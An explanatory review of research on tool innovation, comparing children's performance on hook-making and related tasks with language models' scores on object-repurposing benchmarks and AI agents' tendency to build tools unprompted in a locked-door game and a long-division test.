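Some of the evidence from tool-making fits this proposal. Children still did poorly when researchers gave them ready-made hooks that were too big for the tube or had a curl at the end. They already had a hook, so they seemed unable to see how to change its shape. Children do better when they can make a tool by adding or removing a piece than when they have to reshape a wire. However, they find it about as hard to invent a hook by joining wooden pieces as by bending a wire, so the bending itself is unlikely to be the obstacle.

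Colbourne and colleagues tested the proposal with a task that required no tool-making. They built a clear plastic box with a small platform inside, which held a ball containing a sticker. The child had to push open a gate near the bottom with a thick wooden rod, then knock the ball off the platform by poking a thin straw through a hole higher up. In the sequential version, the gate stayed open, so the child could use one tool and then the other. In the concurrent version, a piece of sponge made the gate swing shut, so the child had to hold it open with the rod in one hand while using the straw with the other.

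The researchers tested 98 children from three school years, whom they describe as 5-, 7- and 9-year-olds. Each child first practiced using a stick to get a ball out of a simpler box, and got a hint if necessary. The children then had up to three minutes on each of the two versions, and about half started with each one.

| Age group | Sequential version | Concurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-olds | 16% | 0% |
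| 7-year-olds | 60% | 34% |
| 9-year-olds | 77% | 43% |

Clumsiness does not seem to explain the difference among the older children. Once the straw had touched the ball, those who succeeded took about as long to knock it down in one version as in the other. Only two children ran out of time after working out the concurrent solution. Every 9-year-old who had failed could solve the puzzle alone after a demonstration.

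By contrast, of the 32 five-year-olds who saw the demonstration, eight needed a further hint and 13 needed someone to help them with one of the tools. So their 0% partly reflects trouble using two tools at once, as well as trouble thinking of it. The innovation gap is much clearer in the 9-year-olds.

The results fit the proposal but do not establish it. Using two tools at once demands more attention as well as more spatial imagination, and the experiment did not measure what the children imagined. A child could also solve the sequential version by luck, poking the rod into the lower hole without knowing what the gate was for. Experience with the gate also helped, as 35% of children who had already tried the sequential version solved the concurrent one, compared with 15% of those who met the concurrent version first.

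Many of the children who failed hardly explored. On the sequential version, 29 of the 45 who failed tried only one of the two tools, and 32 tried only the upper hole. They may have been repeating what had worked on the practice box. On the concurrent version, though, 19 of the 70 who failed pushed the gate open, so they had found an important part of the mechanism but still did not combine the two actions.

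### What two-year-olds can invent

Despite the hook results, young children do invent some ways of using tools, as Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) show in *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*. The researchers turned 12 ways in which wild chimpanzees or orangutans use tools into games with a sticker as the prize. Fishing for termites became fishing for bits of scouring pad with a stick that had Velcro on the ends, and dipping for honey became dipping a stick into a tube of paint.

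Fifty children between about two and three and a half years old each tried four of the games. The researchers first had them break some wooden sticks to show them that breaking things was allowed. The researchers counted a behavior as one children could invent if at least two children used the tool correctly without having seen anyone do it.

Children met this standard in 11 of the 12 games. The exception was cracking a plastic nut with a clay hammer, which only one child tried to do the right way, and that child failed. Children also succeeded more often with behaviors that are common among wild apes (44% of trials) than with rarer ones (19%), which suggests that the same tasks are hard for children and apes.

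However, the two-child standard shows that an invention is possible at this age, but not that it is common. Children used the tool correctly in 66% of trials but got the sticker in only 32%. Often they had the right idea but could not carry it out. In a game that involved levering a hole open, 12 of 15 children used the stick correctly, but only one succeeded.

These games also required much less invention than the hook task, because a suitable tool was usually lying next to the box. The child only had to realize what the stick was for. One version of one game involved a little tool-making, since children had to pull a paper leaf off the stick before fishing with it. In that version, 8 of 17 children used the stick correctly, compared with 11 of 15 when the stick had no leaf. The groups are too small to be sure that the leaf caused the difference, but such an effect would fit the other evidence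 that having to change a tool makes a task harder.

Some slightly older children can invent ways of using two tools. Reindl, Tennie and colleagues (2022), in *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*, gave preschoolers tasks such as using a short stick to reach a longer one, which could then reach the sticker. They also tested whether children would pierce a barrier with one tool and reach through with another, or use one tool to make another work better. In one task, children could soak up water with cotton wool and lift the wool out with a stick. Children from the age of three solved all three kinds of problem, though success rates were low. So when 5-year-olds fail the concurrent version of the plastic box, the reason is not a general inability to combine tools.

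### Culture and setting

Most of these children grew up in rich countries, surrounded by manufactured objects and adults who teach them. Children who have to make more of their own toys might be better at inventing tools. Beck and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Nielsen and colleagues that tested this with children aged three to five from Bushman communities in South Africa. None of the 24 children made a hook, and they performed no differently from children in an Australian city. Colbourne and colleagues report that researchers have found the same difficulty among children in the Congo.

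These comparisons are good evidence that the difficulty is not limited to children raised in the West, but weaker evidence that upbringing makes no difference. Hardly any three- to five-year-olds anywhere make a hook, so there is little room for one group to do worse than another.

Cultural differences do appear on easier tasks. In *Creation across culture*, children had to complete unfinished tools to push a sticker out of a horizontal tube. The Western group completed the tools more often than the non-Western groups, which all performed similarly. But many of the children who did not complete a tool found another way to use it to get the sticker. Counting only finished tools would have missed these solutions, just as counting only hooks misses the children who dragged the bucket out.

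In *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, Neldner, Reindl and colleagues (2020) gave the tasks based on ape behavior to 74 Bushman children in South Africa and 77 children in an Australian city, all aged two to five. Both groups produced all 12 behaviors, although the researchers counted nut-cracking if only one child in a group did it. The Australian children succeeded more often, getting the reward by using the tool correctly in 58% of trials, compared with 32% for the Bushman children.

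Much of this difference may have little to do with invention. The Australian children picked up the tool in 92% of trials and the Bushman children in 66%, a gap almost as large as the one in correct use (83% and 53%). A child who never picks up the tool may be wary of the situation, uninterested or hungry, and Neldner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Bushman children may not have eaten that morning. The games also used polystyrene balls and modeling clay, which are common in Australian preschools and much rarer in the Bushman communities. A child who already knows that modeling clay is soft has an advantage in a game that involves poking a hole in it.

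Setting may matter within a single culture too. Neilson and colleagues cite a 2016 museum study by Sheridan and colleagues in which 44% of four- to five-year-olds solved the hook task, compared with 8% to 20% in other studies of that age group. Museums encourage children to handle things, which may have put them in an inventive mood. But families who visit museums also differ from those of a typical school class, so the result does not show that the setting caused the difference.

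### Is the problem inventing or reshaping?

Children struggle even when they do not have to reshape anything, so the difficulty is not only about reshaping materials. Most of the 5-year-olds failed even the easier version of the plastic box task, which involved no tool-making. Beck and colleagues describe another task without reshaping, devised by Hanus and colleagues, in which children could get a peanut out of a tube by pouring in water to float it to the top. Only 9% of four-year-olds, 42% of six-year-olds and 58% of eight-year-olds thought of it. Children reach a 50% success rate at about the same age as on the unbending task.

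The hook is still harder than these tasks. In the pooled data, children reach 50% success on it about two and a half years later than on unbending. Having to imagine and produce a new shape is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but tasks that require no reshaping can be just as hard. Fewer than half of the 9-year-olds solved the concurrent version of the plastic box, which is about as difficult as the hook. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how many steps they take and how easily a child can stumble on the answer.

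"Innovation" may not be a single ability either. Neilson and colleagues also gave their 83 children a tube with a token floating out of reach, along with marbles and cork balls painted to look the same. Children could raise the water by dropping in the marbles, which sink. This task was solved by 59% of the children, and the hook task by 48%. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, about 28% would have solved both, and 32% did. One small study cannot rule out a common ability, but in this one, success on the hook task barely predicted success on the water task.

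The innovation gap thus extends beyond reshaping, but it is not a general inability to invent. Two-year-olds can discover what a stick is for when it is in front of them, while many nine-year-olds fail when they have to work out an arrangement that nothing in front of them suggests. The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on how much of the solution the child has to imagine.

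## Can language models find new uses for familiar objects?

A language model cannot bend a pipe cleaner, so researchers have mostly tested models on an easier form of tool innovation, in which a suitable object is already available and the solver only has to realize what it could be used for. Two-year-olds do this when they realize that the stick beside a box can be used to fish something out of it. In the first experiments, models did worse than young children. Some later models matched adults, but on the largest benchmark both models and people usually answered incorrectly.

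### Replacing a missing tool

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave children, adults and five language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The teapot was the right answer because of its round base, although it looks nothing like a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help draw a circle, and the stove was irrelevant. In a second condition, participants saw the same objects and had to say which would "go best" with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

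The 42 children, aged three to seven, watched animations of the problems, while the models received text. Because the order of the options could change a model's answer, the researchers asked the models each question six times, once for every possible order.

| | Matching objects | Replacing the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
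| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 9%, so far below chance that the associated object probably led it to the wrong answer.

Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation, as part of a wider argument that such models imitate and do not innovate. GPT-4's results already supported this suggestion less than the older models' results did. A May 2023 preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, had no GPT-4 results and described the models as "much less capable" than children and adults. The final version, published that October, dropped "much". Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, add that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concluded that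 children struggle with tool innovation.

The two conditions also do not measure an innovation gap, because the matching condition included no demonstration and a model could answer it just by knowing which words tend to occur together. GPT-4 scored only seven points lower on replacing tools than on matching, and each score had a standard error of more than four points.

### New questions and newer models

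Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new questions so that models could not have seen the answers in their training data. They also added a second tempting wrong answer to each. In one question, the task was to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, and the choices were a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a beach towel. In the first experiment, 100 British adults chose the right object 85.8% of the time.

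In the researchers' conference paper, *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7% across all prompts and settings, and GPT-4o averaged 74.5%. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o's best score was 85.0%, which it reached when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

The models' written answers suggest what had changed. One question asked for something to carry water in, and the right answer was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it 10% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected the cap because it is designed to keep water out, although the same property lets an upturned cap hold water. Psychologists call this kind of error functional fixedness, in which knowing an object's usual function makes it harder to see another use. A model's explanation is not a reliable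 record of how it reached its answer, but GPT-3.5 had clearly learned the relevant fact and still failed to use it.

Both models did very badly on one question that 80% of people answered correctly, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The right answer was a ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut soft food, but the models tended to choose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may be hard to get without handling such objects. However, a peeler does have a blade, so the right answer is arguably less clear here than in the other questions.

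The second experiment used the same 20 questions with 296 people and added two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some participants chose from nine objects instead of four, and others saw pictures of the four objects instead of their names.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 86% | not tested | 83% |
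| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | 81% | not tested | 60% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 32% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 35% | not tested |

The extra options lowered the scores of people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 by 9 to 10 points each. If the two models had relied heavily on guessing or elimination, they would probably have lost more than people did. GPT-4o did as well with pictures as with words, but Claude 3.5 scored 28 points lower with pictures on the same problems. This is a clear case of jaggedness, because the difference between the models went from small to very large when the format changed, even though the problems required the same inventions.

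This is good evidence that by 2024 some models could match adults at recognizing an unusual use, but weaker evidence that they were reasoning about something new. Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen the general pattern of using a familiar object for an unfamiliar purpose in training, even if these 20 examples were new. GPT-4o and people scored nearly the same, but with so few questions, their scores could easily have been a few points apart on another set.

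### Finding the right part of the right object

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, May 2026) requires a model to name both a suitable object and the part of it to use. It uses a database of about 3,800 household objects. GPT-5.2 divided each object into parts and listed each part's physical properties, such as shape and stiffness, and its current state, such as wet or empty. It then listed the part's affordances, the actions that these properties make possible. A key can cut open a sealed box, for example, because it has a rigid, sharp tip. Affordances also depend on state, so an empty vacuum bag can store things while a full one can serve as a cushion. The database contains about 157,000 affordances, each with conditions, such as that a piece of broken glass only cuts things softer than itself.

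The researchers built the tasks backwards from the answers:

1. They picked an affordance from the database, sampling both common and rare ones.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a short first-person story in which someone needs that affordance, without mentioning it.
3. A language model checked whether another part of the same object would do the job better. If so, the researchers rejected the affordance and picked another.
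4. They added between 3 and 12 other objects, leaving out any that the checking model judged better than the intended answer.

This produced about 14,000 tasks. The model being tested reads the story and a description of every object and its parts, then chooses an object and a part and explains how to use them.

On average, the ten models chose the right object in 51% of tasks, and both the right object and the right part in 19%. Random guessing would get the object right in about 14% of tasks and both right in about 2%. The models did far better than chance, but when they chose the right object, they named the right part only 37% of the time.

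| | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57% | 12% |
| People (100 tasks) | 45% | 15% |

Surprisingly, all five open models, which anyone can download, beat all five closed ones on the stricter measure. Even the very small Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a split between discovering new uses and reasoning about them. When GPT-5.2 chose the right object and part, a judge model rated its explanation 3.9 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.6 for Qwen3-32B. But the judge rated each model only on the tasks that model got right, so the two ratings cover different tasks. The researchers also warn that differences between model families can depend on prompting and implementation.

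GPT-5 Nano was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding the right object, but Gemini was better at getting both the object and the part right. With 14,000 tasks, this reversal is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that a single general ability to repurpose objects does not explain the scores. However, both measures test recognizing a use, so the result does not distinguish using tools from inventing them.

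Models also did better when the other objects had affordances similar to those of the correct object, perhaps because these hinted at the kind of solution needed. Similarly, children were more likely to make a hook if a hook shape was visible. Models did worse on rarer uses.

Qian and colleagues also tried a version with 1,400 tasks in which a model had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving them all at the start. Qwen3-32B fell from 25% to 7% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 8%, so Qwen lost its lead. GPT-5.2 took only 2.6 turns on average before answering, and many children who failed the plastic box task also explored very little. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 here, although it had helped GPT-4o a lot with Gjerde's questions.

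### How good is the benchmark?

The low scores show a weakness in the models only if the accepted answers are clearly the best ones. GPT-5.2 generated both the annotations and the tasks, so its mistakes and preferences about household objects could end up in the answer key. This gave it no obvious advantage, since it scored below average. Oddly, it failed more than four times out of five to recover answers it had helped create. This may be because working from a problem to a solution is often harder than the reverse, but the stories may also have several good answers.

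The benchmark accepts only one object and part per task. Qian and colleagues argue that this allows rigorous comparison between models, and they ran checks intended to remove tasks with a better alternative. The judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also chose the accepted answer over the models' wrong answers more than 95% of the time. That result is less convincing because the researchers had given the judge a written justification for the accepted answer.

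Other ratings by the same judge suggest that many of the rejected answers would have worked. GPT-5.2's plans averaged 4.4 out of 5 for feasibility when it chose the accepted object and part, and 4.3 when it got both wrong. Qwen3-32B's average fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Accepting only one answer may therefore have lowered GPT-5.2's score more than Qwen's, so their ranking doesn't reliably show which is better at repurposing objects. However, when the judge had to explain why the wrong answers were inferior, it mostly cited objects whose shape or material did not suit the job.

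The judge doesn't affect the headline scores of 51% and 19%, which depend only on whether a model's choice matches the answer key. *MacGyver* (2024), an earlier benchmark that Qian and colleagues describe, instead has models write a plan for an everyday problem, such as getting debris out of a deep pool with a short skimmer, half a pool noodle, leaking goggles and a pair of long tongs. Open answers like this allow several solutions, but a person or, often, another model has to grade them. Exact matching is more objective but gives no credit for a good alternative.

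The human baseline makes the models' low scores harder to interpret. Ten people with a science or engineering background attempted 100 of the tasks. They got the object right 45% of the time and both object and part 15% of the time, slightly below the average model. With only 100 tasks, the difference is too small to show that people are worse. Qian and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the effort of keeping track of many objects, parts and properties from text alone. That is plausible, since people would probably do better if they could see and handle the objects, but it also means that the test partly measures how well someone searches a long written description. After seeing the accepted answers, the participants rated them only 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

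The 19% average therefore doesn't show that models lack an ability most people have. Gjerde and colleagues' questions are better for comparing models with people, because people mostly agree on the answers.

### The same test with pictures

A follow-up benchmark replaces the written descriptions with images. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a model sees an artificially generated picture of a scene and can ask for a closer view of any object or part before answering. Of the eight models tested on the 333 tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B did best, choosing the right object and part in 24% of them, compared with 19% for GPT-5.4. The difference of 16 tasks could easily be due to chance.

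GPT-5.4 looked closely at fewer than two objects per task, compared with almost five for Qwen3-VL-32B. When GPT-5.4 named the right object, it had inspected that object only about half the time. But inspecting more objects did not guarantee a higher score, since Qwen3-VL-8B inspected about three times as many as GPT-5.4 and scored the same.

Objects with similar affordances tended to make this version of the task harder, although they had acted as a hint in the text version. They may therefore help only when a model can read about every property.

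This benchmark also accepts only one answer per task, and one of the paper's examples shows the problem with that. A metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall, and the user wants a small protector to prevent dents. The accepted answer is the rubber pads on the ends of a shower curtain rod, but one model chose a soft towel. Qian and colleagues reasonably argue that a towel could bunch up or slip, though many people would surely try it first.

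Further training made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on examples from 868 other tasks, teaching them to inspect objects systematically and to reject tempting but unsupported answers. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, raised its score from 16% to 42% and needed a third as many turns. The training tasks shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It may have learned to explore better, or just which kinds of answer the database favors, since both sets of tasks came from the same source. Either way, the original 16% was not a fixed limit for a model of that size.

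Models released since mid-2026 appear to have no published results on these object-repurposing tests. The newest models in the studies, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### Why choosing is easier than inventing

Most of these tests include the right answer in a list of options. A model that would never have thought of a swimming cap can still work out that one would hold water once it is listed. The list also shows that a solution exists and that nothing has to be made, and it lets the solver rule out bad options. This is closer to choosing a ready-made hook than to inventing one. Making the search even a little harder lowered scores. Adding five options reduced every score in Gjerde and colleagues' experiment, and having to ask for descriptions cut most models' CreativityBench scores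 by more than half.

Other researchers use open-ended tests instead of a list of options. In the Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compares thousands of human ideas for using a brick or a knife with ideas from GPT-5-mini, and also draws on answers from 66 language models. *IDEAFix* (2026), which used a different kind of open-ended test, found that some prompts made models' ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas remained very similar. A multiple-choice test could not have detected this similarity, because every model chooses from the same few options.

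Listing uses for a brick also differs from inventing a tool. Similar tests did not predict which children would make a hook, and a model might likewise list fifty uses for a brick but fail to think of one when a task required it. Neither kind of test measures whether a solver with a job to do would think of using a tool without a list of candidates or a hint that a tool would help.

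## Do AI agents build a tool when nobody tells them to?

Language models can write working software tools, and researchers have built many systems that use this ability since 2023, but in the best-known ones they tell the model to make a tool. In July 2026, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested models with a game in which a tool was useful but the instructions did not mention it. Larger models generally won more often, but some of them built the tool less often than smaller models did, though it is less clear that this was a mistake.

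### Tools made to order

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, describe LATM, a system in which one model makes a tool and a cheaper model uses it. The researchers gave GPT-4 three examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and told it to write a general Python function to solve them. GPT-4 checked the function on three more examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then used it on the remaining problems. With the function, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the meeting task rose from 19% to 100%.

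In LATM, a separate model called the dispatcher decides whether an existing tool suits each new problem or the system needs a new one, and it decided correctly about 96% of the time. But the dispatcher's prompt sets out this choice, so it doesn't have to come up with the idea that a tool might help.

In *CREATOR*, a similar system, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to create tools and showed it examples. They wrote 2,000 problems that existing tools could not easily solve, and in some runs they gave ChatGPT hints about the tool to make. Accuracy was 63.8% with no hint, 67.2% with a hint about what the tool should do, and 75.7% when the hint also covered the tool's inputs and outputs. Even in the runs without hints, ChatGPT was told to make a tool.

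Voyager, an agent built by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), comes closer to independent discovery. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. GPT-4 proposed its own goals, wrote programs to achieve them and saved the successful ones for later use. Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other systems tested, and was the only one to craft a diamond tool.

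However, the researchers told GPT-4 to make its programs generic and reusable, and GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft from its training. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give the example of obtaining rotten flesh, which zombies drop when killed. A new player has to discover this, but GPT-4 had almost certainly read about it.

Newer systems still prompt the model to make tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that starts with only a command line and writes its own tools as it works. The researchers gave it examples of tools and asked it after every step whether making one would help. They found that it needed this reminder to make tools useful for the particular problem. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent fixed 75.4% of 500 software problems, compared with 70.6% for the same agent without the tool-making instructions.

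*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares what triggers tool-making in several recent systems. The trigger is usually part of the system's design. For example, one system makes tools for each cluster of training problems, and another makes them while training on tool-building tasks.

### Splitting success into parts

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues record three events each time an agent attempts a task. The agent may hold all the parts of the tool at once, it may build the tool, and it may win, meaning that it completes the task within its budget. From these events they define five quantities:

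- Curiosity, C, is the probability that the agent holds the parts.
- Recognition, R, is the probability that it builds the tool, given that it holds the parts.
- Efficiency, E, is the probability that it wins, given that it has built the tool.
- Grind success, G, is the probability that it wins without building the tool.
- Success, S, is the overall probability that it wins.

An agent that wins has either built the tool or not, so S is the probability of winning with the tool plus the probability of winning without it. The second of these is G. An agent can't build the tool without holding the parts, so the probability that it builds the tool is C × R. Multiplying this by E gives the probability that it builds the tool and wins. Therefore:

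S = CRE + G

Suppose an agent plays 100 games. It holds the parts in 80, builds the tool in 40 of those and wins 36 of the 40. It also wins 30 games without the tool. Then C is 0.8, R is 0.5, E is 0.9 and G is 0.3, so S is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Another agent might build the tool in only 5 games but win 75 by grinding (slow, direct effort). A benchmark that reported only success would rank the second agent higher without showing that it rarely built the tool.

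The formula is true by definition for any agent, so it can't show that curiosity, recognition and efficiency are separate abilities. It only shows where one agent's results differ from another's.

### The locked-door game

The researchers named their game Lomekwi, after the site of the first documented human tool use. The agent is in a vault with n locked doors and has to open them all within a fixed number of actions. It can examine an object, combine two objects it holds, or use an object on a door. Each of these counts as one action, but picking up everything on the ground doesn't count toward the limit.

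When the agent examines a door, it gets a key to a random door, possibly one it already has, and a shard of one of T types. One particular pair of shard types combines to make a machine, and using the machine on a door produces that door's key. The agent can therefore either grind by examining doors until it has every key, or build the machine.

With ten doors and four types of shard, building is faster on average. A grinding agent finds new keys quickly at first, but when only one key is missing, each search has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Collecting all ten keys takes an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29, searches. Using the keys takes another ten actions, for a total of about 39.

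When the agent builds, finding all four shard types takes 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 8.3 searches on average, and finding the right pair among the six possible takes 3.5 attempts on average. Opening the doors then takes at most 20 actions, because each door needs one action to produce its key and one to use it. The estimated total is at most about 32 actions, and usually less, because the agent also finds some keys while it searches for shards.

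The researchers set the budget at 1.2 times the expected length of grinding, which is 47 actions in this case. An agent that only grinds has about an 81% chance of finding every key in time, while one that sets out to build the machine has at least a 99% chance.

Building remains worthwhile until very late in the game. If the agent holds all four shard types and lacks only one key, grinding takes another ten searches on average. Building takes an average of 4.5 actions, made up of 3.5 attempts to find the right pair and one action to produce the key. Either way, the agent needs one more action to use the key.

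To limit how much the model could rely on recall from training, the researchers renamed every object at random in each game. Claude Opus won 24 of 40 games when the names were invented words such as "mifkand", though it made up rules and magical objects. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of what it held and won none. It won 26 with single letters, so the researchers used letters in the main experiment.

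In this game, a high C mostly shows that the agent kept searching and picked things up, which makes "curiosity" a misleading name for it. The command that picks up a key also picks up any shards on the ground, so even an agent looking only for keys collects the parts. With four shard types, an agent that picks everything up has about an 89% chance of holding the right two after ten searches.

### Is it a mistake not to experiment?

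These calculations assume that the agent knows the rules, but the models did not know them. The opening message listed the available actions, including combining two objects, and stated the goal and the budget, but it did not mention a machine. The models also had instructions to think briefly and use as few actions as possible, which discourage experiments.

An agent that doesn't know about the machine has to decide whether experimenting is worth the actions it takes. In the game with ten doors and four shard types, trying all six pairs takes six actions. If none of the pairs did anything, the agent would have time for only 31 searches instead of 37, and its chance of finding every key would fall from 81% to 66%. If one of them made the machine, its chance of winning would rise to at least 99%. On these figures, planning to try every pair improves the agent's chances only if it thinks there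 is at least a 45% chance that one of them makes something this useful.

A cautious agent could reasonably assign a lower probability. It also can't know that only shards combine with each other, so it might have to test keys as well. But the game has an action for combining objects and keeps dropping objects with no other obvious purpose, which is a strong clue that they combine into something.

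Not experimenting is much harder to defend in the games with only two shard types. There is only one pair of different shards to try, so a failed experiment uses one action and lowers the chance of winning by about two percentage points. Trying the pair is worthwhile if the agent thinks it has even a 10% chance of working. The headline results combine games with two, three and four shard types, so they include both cases where ignoring the shards is a clear mistake and cases where it is arguably sensible.

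### What the models did

The researchers tested three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model played 180 games, 20 for each combination of 9, 10 or 11 doors and 2, 3 or 4 shard types.

Larger models generally won more games, but they did not always build more machines. Claude Opus, the largest Claude model tested, built the machine less often than Haiku, the smallest. The version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) built it less often than the version with 4 billion. The larger models usually held the necessary shards and generally did well once they had a machine, but they were less likely to recognize that they could combine the shards.

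A harder version of the game, in which two shards make a "supershard" and two supershards make the machine, gave a similar result. Sonnet and Opus were much less likely than Haiku to make a supershard. Once an agent had made one, its chance of completing the machine was about the same for models of different sizes. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suspect a selection effect, since the runs in which Sonnet or Opus made a supershard were probably those in which the model was already inclined to experiment.

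Selection could also affect the main results. The researchers calculate recognition only from games in which the agent held the right shards, and efficiency only from games in which it built the machine. The kinds of games that qualify may differ between models. If a large model builds only when it has plenty of actions left, its efficiency will look high even if it is no better at using the machine.

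With 180 games, the margin of error on a model's overall build rate is at most about seven percentage points. The small number of models is a bigger weakness, because three Claude models are too few to establish a trend. They also differ in version as well as size. Opus 4.8 is a later version than Haiku 4.5, so changes in training could explain the difference between them. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the researchers could only rank them by size.

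In the Qwen3.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model built the machine more often than either the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, or the largest, so building did not decline steadily with size. The researchers left the smallest model and three of the other six Qwen models out of their main charts because these four built too few machines for a reliable estimate of efficiency.

The game also doesn't show whether Opus was unable to think of the machine or did not consider the experiment worthwhile. The researchers could have found out by telling Opus that a useful machine existed, but they did this only in another test.

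### The long-division test

In this test, the model had to divide one large number by another, such as a 12-digit number by a 6-digit one. It also had 4 to 20 tools with names such as "tool_k", all with the same description, that they might or might not help. It could work out the answer itself or try the tools one at a time to see whether one gave the answer.

During the test, every tool returned "no result". The researchers then treated each tool in turn as the one that would have worked, and checked whether the model had called it before submitting an answer. So recognition is roughly the share of the tools that a model tried. A model that tried 3 of 12 tools would score 0.25 on that problem, and one that solved it by hand without trying any tools would score zero.

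The test used 16 Qwen models from three generations. In the newest, Qwen3.5, recognition fell steadily as the models got larger:

| Qwen3.5 model | Tool calls per problem | Recognition | Recognition when told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Overall success rose from 0.46 for the 2B model to 0.88 for the 27B model. The larger model rarely needed the tools because it solved 157 of the 180 problems by hand, compared with 35 for the smaller one. It called no tools in 154 problems. The smaller model usually could not do the division and had nothing else to try, so its higher recognition is not a sign of greater insight.

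The 27B model's low score therefore mostly reflects its competence at long division. The tools had no useful descriptions, and the model had instructions to act efficiently. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues object that grinding is often shortsighted, because a method that works on small problems may fail on large ones. That is true in general, but their test did not reward the model for finding a tool it could reuse.

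The older Qwen models provide better evidence of a mistake. Qwen3's recognition peaked at 0.93 for the 8B model and fell to 0.06 for the 32B model, which solved none of the 180 problems by hand. The 32B model's attempts at division failed, and it hardly tried the alternative, although the budget allowed it. Qwen2.5's recognition also fell, from 0.72 for the 3B model to about 0.15 for the 14B and 32B models.

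### Unable or unwilling?

The researchers then repeated the test with one change, telling the models that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem but not which one. The 27B model's recognition rose from 0.02 to 0.60, and its average number of tool calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6. Recognition rose from 0.15 to 0.89 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and from 0.06 to 0.85 for the largest Qwen3 model.

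This shows that the large models could search through a set of tools and would do so when there was a reason to. They scored low in the original test because they tended not to try tools with unclear purposes.

This result doesn't show that the models would have suspected on their own that one of the tools worked, because the new prompt told them so. They still had to find out which one, but they could do that by trying each tool in turn. A child who makes a hook after seeing a finished one has had similar help.

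Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute some models' low scores to overconfidence, arguing that a mid-sized model is confident enough to attempt the division but not good enough to complete it. Qwen3.5 9B fits this description, since it called no tools in 80 of the 180 problems even when it had information that one would work. But they inferred overconfidence from tool calls and sample transcripts, and did not measure or change the models' confidence. They suggest asking a model to estimate its chance of solving a problem by hand before it chooses a method.

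Their explanation also fits the locked-door game less well. In long division, a better model can get more answers right by hand, so it needs a tool less. In the game, the keys fall at random, so with ten doors even a perfect grinder would run out of actions in about one game in five. A stronger model can avoid wasting actions but can't improve its luck. Ignoring the shards in the game is therefore harder to justify than ignoring the tools in long division.

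The long-division test also can't confirm the finding about building, because the models had no parts to gather or combine. Both tests included an optional, unexplained alternative to slow work, and in both some larger models tried it less.

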